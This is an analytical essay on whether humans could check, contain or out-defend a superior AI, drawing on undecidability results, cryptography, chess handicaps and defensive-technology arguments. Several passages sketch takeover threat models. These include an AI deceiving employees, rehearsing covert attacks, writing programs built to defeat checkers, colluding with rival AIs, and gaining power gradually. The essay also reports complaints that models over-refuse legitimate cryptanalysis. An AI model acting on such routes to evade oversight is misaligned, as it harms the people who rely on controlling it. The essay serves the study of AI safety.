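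A study of ageing might need two years of planning and analysis and three years of waiting for mice to grow old. If an AI did the planning and analysis in a day, the study would still take three years. The AI could save time by running many experiments at once, choosing them better or finding a sign of ageing that appears before death. Amodei expected intelligence to get around most of these limits over time, apart from physical laws, and predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10.

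### Steering instead of forecasting

An agent can often succeed without forecasting far ahead. According to Heninger, professional pinball players keep the ball away from the chaotic part of the table by catching it on a flipper and aiming it up a ramp that returns it to them. A commenter on the AI Impacts pinball post replied that control usually looks like this, because it is foolish to get into situations that take genius to survive. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* similarly accepts that chaos limits a superintelligence but denies that this would stop it from outsmarting humanity and taking over.

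Regular correction can keep exponentially growing errors small. Suppose a player can see the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre and nudge it after every bounce. The error grows to half a millimetre before the player measures again and corrects the ball's path, so it never gets much larger. In general, if the player corrects the course at intervals of T, the error stays near δe^(λT) however long the game lasts, where δ is the measurement error and λ is the rate at which errors grow. The player therefore only needs to forecast as far as the next correction.

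Sensitivity to small changes can even reduce the effort needed to steer a system. In the early 1980s, NASA engineers redirected the ISEE-3 spacecraft from its position between the Earth and the Sun to a comet, which it reached in 1985. The spacecraft had little fuel, but the engineers chose a route on which small pushes, together with several passes by the Moon, produced large changes of course.

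An agent can't steer a chaotic system if errors grow faster than it can observe and respond, or if it can't predict what its interventions will do. A small disturbance today might decide whether a hurricane forms two months from now, but choosing the right disturbance would require a forecast that the butterfly effect rules out. Controlling the weather would therefore require repeated interventions within the forecast horizon, which need much more energy because their effects have less time to grow.

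An agent that can't control a system may still be able to hedge against its outcomes. A casino can't predict any spin of a roulette wheel, but on a wheel with 37 numbers it keeps 2.7% of each bet on average. After 10,000 separate one-dollar bets on red or black, it has only about a 0.3% chance of having lost money. Hedging works when the odds are stable and no single outcome is ruinous, or when preparing for every likely outcome takes few resources. It fails against a random 128-bit key because nobody can prepare for 2¹²⁸ possibilities.

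AI Impacts suggests that chaos in the brain probably makes some human behaviour unpredictable, which could make it harder for a superintelligence to gain precise, long-term control over anyone. It is still unknown whether the brain as a whole amplifies atomic-scale uncertainty. But a manipulator doesn't need such precise control. It can adjust to each reply in a conversation, and if it needs to deceive only one of fifty employees, it doesn't have to know in advance which one.

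A commenter on AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* suggested asking an AI for plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things. Many good plans don't, but some goals leave little room to correct mistakes. An attacker who has to stay hidden and succeed at the first attempt can't learn from failed attacks on the real system, because the first one may alert the defenders. The attacker can rehearse in a simulation, but its accuracy is limited by what the attacker knows about the system and the people who run it.

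## Do the same limits stop defenders from checking a superior mind?

Before running a powerful AI system, a defender wants to know whether it will do harm. An AI system is a program, and Turing proved that no single method can determine, for every program, even whether it will halt.

Some cases are easy, such as a program that counts from 1 to 1,000 and then stops. Others are harder, even when the program is only a few hundred lines long. One such program goes through every string of symbols, shortest first, runs a proof checker on each one, and stops when the checker accepts a proof that P ≠ NP. It will halt if such a proof exists and run forever if not, but nobody knows which. Running it may not settle the question, because a program that is still going after a century could stop the next day or never.

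### From halting to other behaviour

Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem extends Turing's result to any property that depends only on a program's behaviour, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it has more than 100 lines, which anyone can answer by counting.

Suppose someone had a checker that could tell, for every program, whether it doubles every number it receives. We could use it to find out whether a program Q halts on an input x. We write a new program that takes a number n, runs Q on x, throws away the result and then outputs 2n. The new program doubles every number if Q halts on x, and otherwise never outputs anything, so we could learn from the checker's answer whether Q halts on x. No method can determine this for every program and input, so the checker can't exist.

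The same argument works for other properties. If a program that never outputs anything lacks the property, we replace the doubling step with any program that has it. Otherwise, we apply the argument to the opposite property.

### The case against total containment

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applied this reasoning to AI. The paper describes a guard that receives a program and its input, which may include the state of the world. The guard uses a procedure called Harm to decide whether running the program on that input would harm people. It blocks the program if so and allows it otherwise.

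To show that Harm can't exist, they take any program T with an input I and assume T runs in isolation, so it can't hurt anyone. They then build a second program that runs T on I and then does something harmful. This second program harms people if and only if T halts on I, so Harm would have to solve the halting problem. For example, suppose the program that searches for a proof of P ≠ NP opens a dam's floodgates when it finds one. To classify this program correctly, the guard would have to know whether the proof exists.

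To extend the result from programs to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can run any program and that at least one of its possible actions harms people. A laptop connected to a dam's floodgates would also meet these conditions, so the proof doesn't depend on how intelligent the machine is. They acknowledge that people use smartphones every day without a guarantee that the devices won't cause harm, but doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

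The paper's definition of containment requires the guard to allow every harmless program as well as block every harmful one. A guard that blocks everything would be safe but would fail this test, as would one that blocks the floodgate program because it can't tell whether the program will halt. The theorem shows that any guard that always gives an answer and never allows harm must sometimes block a harmless program.

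Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that, at best, people would have to accept a small but positive error rate. All of those errors could be unnecessary refusals. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) also argue from undecidability that perfect alignment is impossible, and suggest using varied AI agents to keep one another in check.

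### Checking one program instead of all of them

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge pointed out in its February 2021 *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* that engineers need to check particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Likewise, no method can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. CSER also questioned the assumption that a superintelligence must run arbitrary programs. Engineers could in principle build one that doesn't, since the problems people want to solve aren't arbitrary.

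This reply is logically sound, and the proofs about the seL4 kernel are an example of what it describes. Another example comes from a case that Alfonseca and colleagues used to illustrate the difficulty. They noted that, among the simplest possible computers, which have only a handful of internal states, nobody had settled whether about 40 of the five-state machines ever halt. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge completed a machine-checked proof that settled the question for all roughly 17 trillion five-state machines. It had no general method, so it used different arguments for different groups of machines.

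They got stuck on machines with one more state. That year they found a six-state machine whose halting depends on a simple calculation, which starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 1.5, rounding down each time. The machine halts if, at any point, the sequence has produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. At the time, nobody could prove whether this happens.

CSER observes that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. Engineers almost never have a reason to make that effort, but a hostile superintelligence might. CSER's reply therefore helps only defenders who control which programs run. Many AI agents now write and run their own code, so their developers have not imposed the restriction that CSER suggests.

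Real computers also have limited memory, which makes the halting problem solvable in principle. A machine with M bits of memory can be in only 2^M states. If it runs for more steps than that without halting, it must have returned to an earlier state, and it will repeat the same cycle forever. But even 300 bits allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Checking a real machine is therefore decidable but computationally hard in the worst case, which doesn't help a defender who would have to wait 2³⁰⁰ steps for an answer.

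*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI so that it always halts. A single pass through an ordinary neural network already halts, because it consists of a fixed number of calculations. A defender could then test the network on every possible input, though there are 2⁸⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 characters at eight bits each. An agent that repeatedly feeds a network's output back into it may run forever, so Melo and colleagues would limit that loop.

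They also suggest checking each output as the network produces it, which is less demanding. A second program, the judge, examines the output and replaces anything unacceptable with a harmless standard reply. The combined system provably never releases an output that the judge rejects, however complicated the network is. But someone still has to write a judge that recognises harm, which Melo and colleagues say is the main practical difficulty.

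*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) accepts that people can check a single fixed system, but objects that the result doesn't cover whatever the system becomes after it rewrites its own code. The objection is fair, since Rice's theorem rules out a method for checking every possible successor.

The preprint also claims that, under the conditions of its main theorem, no algorithm can tell whether a system known to be safe will still be safe after its next change, but this doesn't follow. Suppose every update replaces the system with the same harmful program. This rule meets the theorem's conditions, but anyone can tell that the next version will be unsafe. A defender can also allow only updates that come with a proof of safety, though this means rejecting good updates that nobody can prove safe.

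### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

A defender might hand the checking to another AI system. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that such a system can't have all three of the following properties:

- **Accuracy.** The system never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know".
- **Trust.** Some group of people assume that the system is accurate.
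- **Human-level reasoning.** Whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it.

An earlier version of the paper called the first property "safety" and the third "AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Those names made the result seem to rule out any safe and trusted AGI, a much broader claim than the definitions support.

In the simplest version of the proof, a system A judges whether programs halt and always finishes. As in Turing's proof, we write a program G that runs A on G itself, then loops forever if A answers that G halts and halts if A gives any other answer. An accurate A can't answer that G halts, because G would then loop forever. A must therefore give some other answer, so G halts. People who trust A to be accurate can follow this argument and conclude that G halts, even though A can never correctly give that answer.

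The people have to trust A, because their proof starts from the assumption that A is accurate. Without that assumption, they couldn't rule out that A wrongly approves G and so sends G into the loop. A could also work out that if A is accurate, G halts. But if A then announced that G halts, the announcement would be wrong.

People face the same problem with questions about themselves. In 1961, the philosopher John Lucas argued from a related theorem by Kurt Gödel that human minds can't be machines. C. H. Whiteley replied with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't agree without contradicting himself. This is hardly a defect in his intelligence, though it would count as one by a standard like Panigrahy and Sharan's. Unlike Lucas, Panigrahy and Sharan aren't trying to show that people can outdo every machine.

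The definition of human-level reasoning is also very strict, since a single failure violates it. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that a system could fail on G and still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Anyone can find out that G halts by running it. But training a new system to handle G doesn't remove the limit, because we can write another program that runs the new system on the program's own code.

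Allowing some error doesn't remove the limit either. Panigrahy and Sharan consider systems that give probabilities, which may be off by up to 25 percentage points. For every such system that always finishes, some program provably halts with a probability of at least 99%, but the system always abstains on it. They prove a similar result for whether a program does something harmful.

Another version applies to programs with a time limit. For any limit of T steps, there is a program that people can quickly prove won't halt in time, if they trust the system, but the system itself must either run for nearly T steps or answer "don't know". No accurate checker can have a shortcut for every program, even when it could answer each question by waiting until the time limit.

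A superior mind that knew how a defender's checker worked could write programs like G on purpose. An accurate checker would return "don't know" for these programs, and a defender who runs only approved programs would refuse them. She would lose nothing by refusing G, which does no useful work. She would lose more if many useful programs were equally hard to check, but the theorem doesn't show that they are.

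### Whom does hardness help?

In cryptography, hardness protects whoever holds the secret, and when people inspect an AI system, that may be the system or its maker. A login program, for example, can store only a fingerprint of the password, made with a one-way function, so that someone who reads the whole program still can't work out the password. A program could use the same method to hide an input that changes its behaviour. An inspector who saw the stored fingerprint could refuse to run the program, but might not recognise anything similar among the billions of numbers in a trained neural network. Under cryptographic assumptions, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* proves that for some language models no efficient filter can reliably screen out harmful prompts, and that screening outputs is also infeasible in some settings.

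The questions defenders most want answered may be among the hardest. Tests can estimate how often a system misbehaves on typical inputs, but a defender facing a clever adversary needs to know whether any input leads to harm. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking whether any input produces a specified kind of output is NP-complete for a common kind of neural network.

Attackers have an advantage over defenders. An attacker who finds a harmful input can show the danger by running the network on it once. A defender has to show that no input is harmful, and there may be no short proof of that. Most theorists believe that NP ≠ coNP, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. It implies that some safe networks have no short proof of safety. If it is true, a safe, honest superintelligence might still be unable to give people a proof of its safety that they could feasibly check.

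Defenders have one advantage over codebreakers, who must attack whatever cipher they are given. A defender who decides what to build can choose a system that is easy to check, just as a cryptographer chooses a problem that is hard to solve. She can keep the program small, limit its running time, forbid it to run unapproved code and reject any design that comes without a proof. None of the theorems here limits how capable such a system could be.

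Instead, the developers of today's leading models mostly train large networks to perform well and then try to find out what the networks will do.

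## How far can hard limits protect a less capable defender?

Switching from 128-bit to 256-bit AES keys takes the defender about 40% more computation, because the cipher runs 14 rounds instead of 10. An attacker who tries every key has 2¹²⁸ times as much work. Few physical defences add so much protection for so little extra work. A castle wall twice as thick, for example, needs twice as much stone and might take an attacker twice as long to break through. The NSA (2024) requires 256-bit AES keys for the most sensitive US government systems, at every level of classification.

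Public-key schemes give the defender a smaller advantage. NIST estimates that a 3,072-bit RSA key is as strong as a 128-bit AES key, but that matching a 256-bit AES key takes a 15,360-bit RSA key, which is five times as long. Decryption work grows roughly as the cube of the key's length, so the longer RSA key requires about 125 times as much. The attacker's work still grows far more, by a factor of 2¹²⁸ for the best known non-quantum attack.

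A quantum computer would remove the defender's advantage, because doubling the length of an RSA key multiplies the work of Shor's algorithm by about eight, the same factor as for the owner's decryption. The advantage therefore depends on the hardness assumption as well as the length of the key.

### The case for defence

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, wrote in his 2016 essay *A Proof of Stake Design Philosophy* that cryptography is one of the few fields where conflict still heavily favours the defender. He argued that castles are easier to destroy than to build, but an ordinary person's cryptographic keys can resist a state. He has since built on this asymmetry to argue for developing technologies that favour defence in general. *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024) lists four kinds, including physical resilience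 and protection against disease.

In one version of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. Buterin (2025) objects in *My response to AI 2027* that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest could fit buildings with air filters and disease sensors.

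Buterin expects computer security to favour defence in the long run. An attacker will find many flaws if only the attacker has a superhuman bug-finder, but developers who have one too can run it before release and fix what it finds. He thinks flaws will remain where people can't say exactly what they want, and in software that nobody considers critical, but not in the systems that keep people alive.

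He relies partly on a graph of falling bug rates from an AI-generated survey, which is weak evidence. The slow repairs that followed Anthropic's bug reports also show that finding a flaw first isn't enough. His reasoning is better than this evidence, because a correct fix removes a flaw for every attacker.

In their 2022 book *Gaming the Future*, Allison Duettmann, Christine Peterson and Mark Miller describe civilisation as already a kind of superintelligence, made up of people, institutions and machines that pursue different goals and keep one another in check. They want to make cooperation voluntary and violations difficult, using cryptography, contracts that programs enforce, and computer systems that give each program only the access it needs. A photo-editing program, for example, could open the picture its user chose but not her bank records. A more capable newcomer to such a world might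 gain more by trading than by fighting rules it can't easily break.

For physical threats, the book proposes joint monitoring instead of cryptography. Mutually suspicious groups would watch for dangerous weapons together, so that no single group controls the defences. This might work, but no theorem guarantees that it would.

### What a hard limit can protect

| What people want to keep | What a hard limit can help them do | What a stronger party can still do |
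|---|---|---|
| Secret messages | Make them unreadable without the key | See who sends them and when, or steal the key |
| Authentic orders | Detect forgeries | Deceive or threaten someone who can sign |
| Ownership records | Block transfers that the owner hasn't signed | Occupy the house that the record describes |
| Rules for joint decisions | Enforce a threshold or count votes correctly | Influence how people vote |
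| Working communications | Detect altered messages | Cut the cable or jam the radio |
| Bodies, factories and power supply | Protect the software that controls them | Destroy them or withhold supplies |
| Political authority | Prove who won a vote | Persuade officials and soldiers to ignore it |

Guarantees for joint decisions can be exact. In 1980, Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that computers exchanging unsigned messages can be guaranteed to reach agreement only if fewer than a third of them are faulty or dishonest. Four computers can tolerate an attacker controlling one of them, and seven can tolerate an attacker controlling two, however clever the attacker is. The guarantee no longer holds if the attacker gains control of three of the seven, for example by bribing their owners.

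A town could encrypt its messages with one-time pads, keep property records that nobody can forge, count its votes with verified software, and still buy all its electricity from a company run by a much more capable AI.

Supplying the town costs the company $10 million a year. The town could instead build its own power station, which would cost the equivalent of between $10 million and $50 million a year. If the AI knew the exact figure, it would charge the town slightly less than that, or about $30 million a year on average.

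The town council keeps the figure secret. Suppose the AI considers every amount in that range equally likely and can make only one offer. The AI's most profitable price is $30 million, because the town would refuse a higher price too often. The town accepts if its own power station would cost more, and otherwise builds one. The town's average cost falls to $25 million, so encryption saves it $5 million a year.

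A second, independent supplier with the same costs could save the town much more, because competition might push the price down towards $10 million. Secrecy also protects the town less than this calculation suggests, because the AI could estimate the cost of a power station from public prices. If the company threatened to cut off the power in midwinter, a station that takes two years to build would come too late. The council might then accept almost any terms, even though the software would count its votes correctly.

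Buterin recognises that much of his case depends on conditions like these. His defences against disease and other physical attacks need local authorities that the leading AI doesn't control, defence systems that it can't hack all at once, and a public that still wants to defend itself. Cryptography and verified software help mainly against hacking.

He also estimates that better air, faster testing and stronger immunity could cut the spread of airborne disease by factors of 4, 3 and 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. In a population without immunity, each person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others, so this reduction would only just stop the most contagious outbreaks. All three factors are guesses about engineering and biology, and an intelligent opponent would try to get around these defenses.

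### Gaining power without breaking anything

A superior agent could gain power without breaking any of these protections. Suppose people own 99% of the world's wealth and AI systems own 1%. If the AI systems' wealth grows by 30% a year and people's by 3%, the AI systems will own more than half after about 20 years, without stealing anything or falsifying any ownership records. People could prevent this by keeping ownership of the AI systems and whatever those systems earn, but that is a legal and political decision.

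Trade has some benefits for the weaker party. In *We Don't Trade With Ants* (2023), Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues that ants could do useful work for people, such as cleaning inside narrow pipes, and that we don't trade with them mainly because we can't communicate. People and AI systems can communicate, so a superintelligence could have more reason to trade with us than we have to trade with ants. But trade doesn't guarantee anyone a living. If a machine can do a job for a dollar an hour, a person doing the same job can't expect to earn much more.

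People may also hand over authority because the AI uses it well. A company that lets an AI choose its suppliers may outcompete one that insists on human judgement, and a minister may come to follow an AI's advice because it is usually right. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control this way without any AI seizing power. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and support, and that dependence weakens as machines replace people. Digital signatures don't prevent this, because people with the authority to sign can approve each transfer.

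Better planning also helps an attacker that does mean to break in, because it can choose where to strike. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that an AI can break the whole defence by winning in any one area sufficient for takeover. If five areas each have an independent 95% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is 77%. The paper also argues that defenders have to obey laws, while a hostile AI doesn't.

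Buterin thinks an attacker may need several things to go right, and that a high chance of partial failure would deter an AI that already has a powerful position to lose. If an attacker must win in five areas and has an independent 50% chance in each, it succeeds only about 3% of the time. A defender would therefore gain a lot from ensuring that no single failure is fatal, for example by keeping water pumps that can run by hand. The defender can do this without outwitting the attacker, but people have to pay for spare equipment that may never be used.

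### How much room is there above human skill?

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Grace asks how far performance can improve beyond the human level. The answer depends on the task. Nobody can beat a perfect player at tic-tac-toe, and chaos limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather. But AI systems are already better than the best human debaters at changing opinions in short text conversations, and nobody knows how much more persuasive they could become.

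Greater resources can also offset greater skill. Chess gives the clearest evidence of how the two compare, because strong programs have played grandmasters after giving up some of their pieces. In 2007, Rybka played eight games against Jaan Ehlvest without one of its pawns and won 5½–2½. The following year, it gave Roman Dzindzichashvili a pawn and the first move, and they tied 4–4. In 2016, Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, then one of the world's top players, with a different handicap in each, winning one and drawing three.

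An extra pawn was therefore roughly enough to make up for a grandmaster's weaker play in those matches. Since then, developers have trained versions of the program Leela for handicap games. These versions have beaten grandmasters in fast games when starting without a knight, and strong amateurs when starting without a queen. They win partly by choosing positions in which a weaker player is likely to make a mistake, even if a perfect opponent would punish the choice.

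Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who worked on both Rybka and Komodo, estimated from experience how much a knight is worth at different levels:

| Rating of the player giving up a knight | Rating of an equal opponent | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 1800 | 600 |
| 1800 | 1400 | 400 |
| 1400 | 1100 | 300 |
| 1100 | 900 | 200 |

A chess player rated 600 points below their opponent would expect to score about 3% in an even game. An extra knight raises this to 50%, but it is worth much less to beginners, who often lose the advantage through mistakes. Similarly, a defender with superior resources has to be competent enough to keep them.

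A large enough advantage can protect even a modest player completely. With a king and queen against a lone king, anyone who has learned the method can force checkmate within ten moves, however intelligent the opponent is. Computers have proved this by checking every position.

Chess leaves out much of what would make a superior opponent dangerous. The pieces can't change sides, and the opponent can't offer a deal that looks good but turns out badly years later. Chess players also know when the game has started, whereas in the real world an AI could begin with few resources and use its skill to acquire more before anyone treats it as an opponent.

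The defender could also use a computer. Someone who starts with an extra knight and copies the moves of a free, weaker chess program would almost certainly beat the strongest program in the world. Buterin hopes for the same arrangement against manipulation, where each person who faces a superhuman persuader has an AI acting for them that is only slightly less capable than the persuader.

### How quickly can defenders replace a broken scheme?

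On 2 December 2026, the NSA urged operators of US national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. A US official told Hindustan Times that the warning concerned a different discovery from Anthropic's lattice papers of two days earlier, though many people connected the two (*NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*). *OpenAI and Anthropic confirm their models found weaknesses in the internet's encryption* (MacDonald, 2026) reported on 5 December that the companies had confirmed this.

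OpenAI and Anthropic said that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the internet's cryptography. NIST's post-quantum standards are not affected. The companies haven't named the affected schemes or published their methods, so outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses are.

The NSA's guidance gives only hints about which cryptographic methods can be broken. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the agency tells operators to remove several unapproved methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, but doesn't say that anyone has weakened them. It also suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't yet be upgraded, which it would be unlikely to do if it knew of a fast way to break RSA at that size.

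Replacing cryptography usually takes many years. NIST began its search for post-quantum schemes in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024. The NSA announced its list of approved post-quantum schemes in 2022, according to a timeline by Stern (2026), but new national security purchases don't have to comply until January 2027. Other US agencies have until 2035 to move all but their most important systems, MeriTalk reports. Britain's timetable also ends in 2035, according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*.

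Liu and colleagues estimate that designing and standardising a new cipher takes five to ten years, while attackers can copy an automated break as fast as their computers allow. If an AI found an attack on a widely used scheme as quickly as Claude found the one on HAWK, most defenders would still rely on that scheme years later.

Much of the delay comes from finding everywhere an organisation uses cryptography. Applications and devices often contain their own copies of cryptographic code, which need separate updates, and some can't be updated at all. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the NSA wants operators to prioritise the hardware that checks a device's own software, because it may be impossible to change after purchase. New equipment should also have spare memory and processing power for future schemes.

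Skilled organisations can move much faster. OpenAI and Anthropic had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

Even a fast replacement can't protect messages that someone has already recorded. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted traffic to decrypt later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca described the problem with a simple inequality. If messages must stay secret for x years, the move to a new scheme takes y years, and someone breaks the old scheme after z years, then some messages will be exposed too early whenever

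x + y > z.

Suppose a hospital needs to keep records secret for 30 years and will take five years to change its encryption, while an eavesdropper copies the encrypted records. If anyone breaks the old scheme within the next 35 years, some patients will lose their privacy too soon. A later upgrade can't help them, because the eavesdropper already has the ciphertext.

Digital signatures are easier to protect, because people only have to replace the scheme before someone can forge them. But each key's owner has to make the switch. More than a million old bitcoins are locked to public keys that anyone can see, and many of their owners have probably died or lost their private keys. If a break seemed near, bitcoin users would have to choose between freezing those coins and letting thieves take them.

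### Hybrids and quick replacement

A hybrid scheme reduces the risk of a sudden break. Two computers agree on two secret keys, each by a different method, then hash the two together to produce the key they use, so an eavesdropper has to break both methods. If each method had an independent 5% chance of failing over the next decade, the chance of both failing would be 0.25%. The real chance could be higher, because one new idea might break both.

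Most hybrids on today's internet combine an elliptic-curve scheme with ML-KEM, which is based on lattices. If someone finds a flaw in ML-KEM, the elliptic-curve scheme still protects users against attackers who have only ordinary computers. A large quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve scheme with Shor's algorithm, leaving the hybrid only as secure as ML-KEM. Adding a scheme based on error-correcting codes, such as HQC, would remove this dependence on lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group wants NIST to standardise a wider variety of public-key schemes, even if some are less efficient, and advises people to use the highest security level that each application can support.

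Being able to change schemes quickly also creates a risk. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using deliberately weak keys, even though stronger ones were available. The software still supported the weak keys, which were left over from US export rules of the 1990s. An organisation that wants to replace its cryptography quickly must therefore also be able to switch off the old scheme.

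Vadim Lyubashevsky, an IBM cryptographer and member of the review group whose advice ITPro reports, says that changing too early can also do harm. Daniele Micciancio, a cryptographer at the University of California, San Diego, says in The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* that abandoning the current migration would leave companies with older schemes such as RSA, which take far fewer quantum resources to break. The review group's advice to continue the migration while preparing to replace the new schemes too seems right, because being wrong about any one of them would be much worse than the extra work of preparing.

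### Do defenders have equally capable AI?

OpenAI and Anthropic gave some defenders a head start by warning the US government privately, but most defenders can't use the unreleased models that found the flaws. The companies say they have restricted access to their findings and are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

Those safeguards also affect defenders, who test a scheme by trying to break it. Liu and colleagues complain that commercial models often refuse legitimate research of this kind, and argue that designers and the public need the same analytical power as attackers. They prefer models that anyone can download and run. Such models would help attackers too, so the result depends on who can act first. A developer can use one to find a flaw before releasing a product, but an attacker may exploit a flaw in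 the billions of devices already in use long before their owners install a fix.

Buterin also favours spreading the technology, because he thinks defence becomes unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead. He explained to 80,000 Hours how a small lead might become a large one. If every AI improves exponentially at the same rate, a system that is 10% more capable than its rival stays 10% ahead. If improvement is faster than exponential, the gap widens. For example, if each system improves at a rate proportional to the square of its capability, the stronger one will be 11 times as capable as the weaker one by the time the weaker one has improved tenfold.

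Estimates of how strongly AI speeds up its own development are still too uncertain to predict which kind of growth to expect. The kind of growth matters more for defenders than the length of any cryptographic key, because Buterin assumes in almost every part of his case that someone on their side keeps up.

The defender's AI also has to be loyal. If it comes from the same company as the attacker, or learned from the same data, both may share the same faults. In *AI 2027*, the leading American and Chinese AIs secretly agree to cooperate instead of protecting their own countries. People who can't verify a superior mind's intentions would have the same difficulty with the AI meant to protect them.

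### Could less intelligent minds stay in power?

People often control others who know far more than they do. Shareholders can dismiss a brilliant chief executive, and elected ministers direct scientists whose work they couldn't do. The less expert side doesn't need to be cleverer, because it holds the votes or the money, can hear from rival experts and can replace anyone who disobeys.

Hard limits can strengthen some of these arrangements. Authenticated orders stop an AI from forging a minister's command, and a threshold rule can prevent any one person from giving away control. Private communication lets people discuss replacing an AI without the AI listening. A sufficiently careful group might rely on these protections against any adversary for a few narrow purposes, such as keeping a message secret or protecting a launch code.

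But a secure vote helps people keep power only if those who carry out the result still obey them and the voters can still judge what is good for them. A much more capable AI could undermine both conditions without forging any ballots. Less intelligent minds could therefore plausibly stay in power while they own the factories and power stations, have several competing AI systems to advise them, and could lose any one of those systems and still manage. If they come to depend on one AI for food, electricity and advice, unbreakable encryption will do little to keep them in power.
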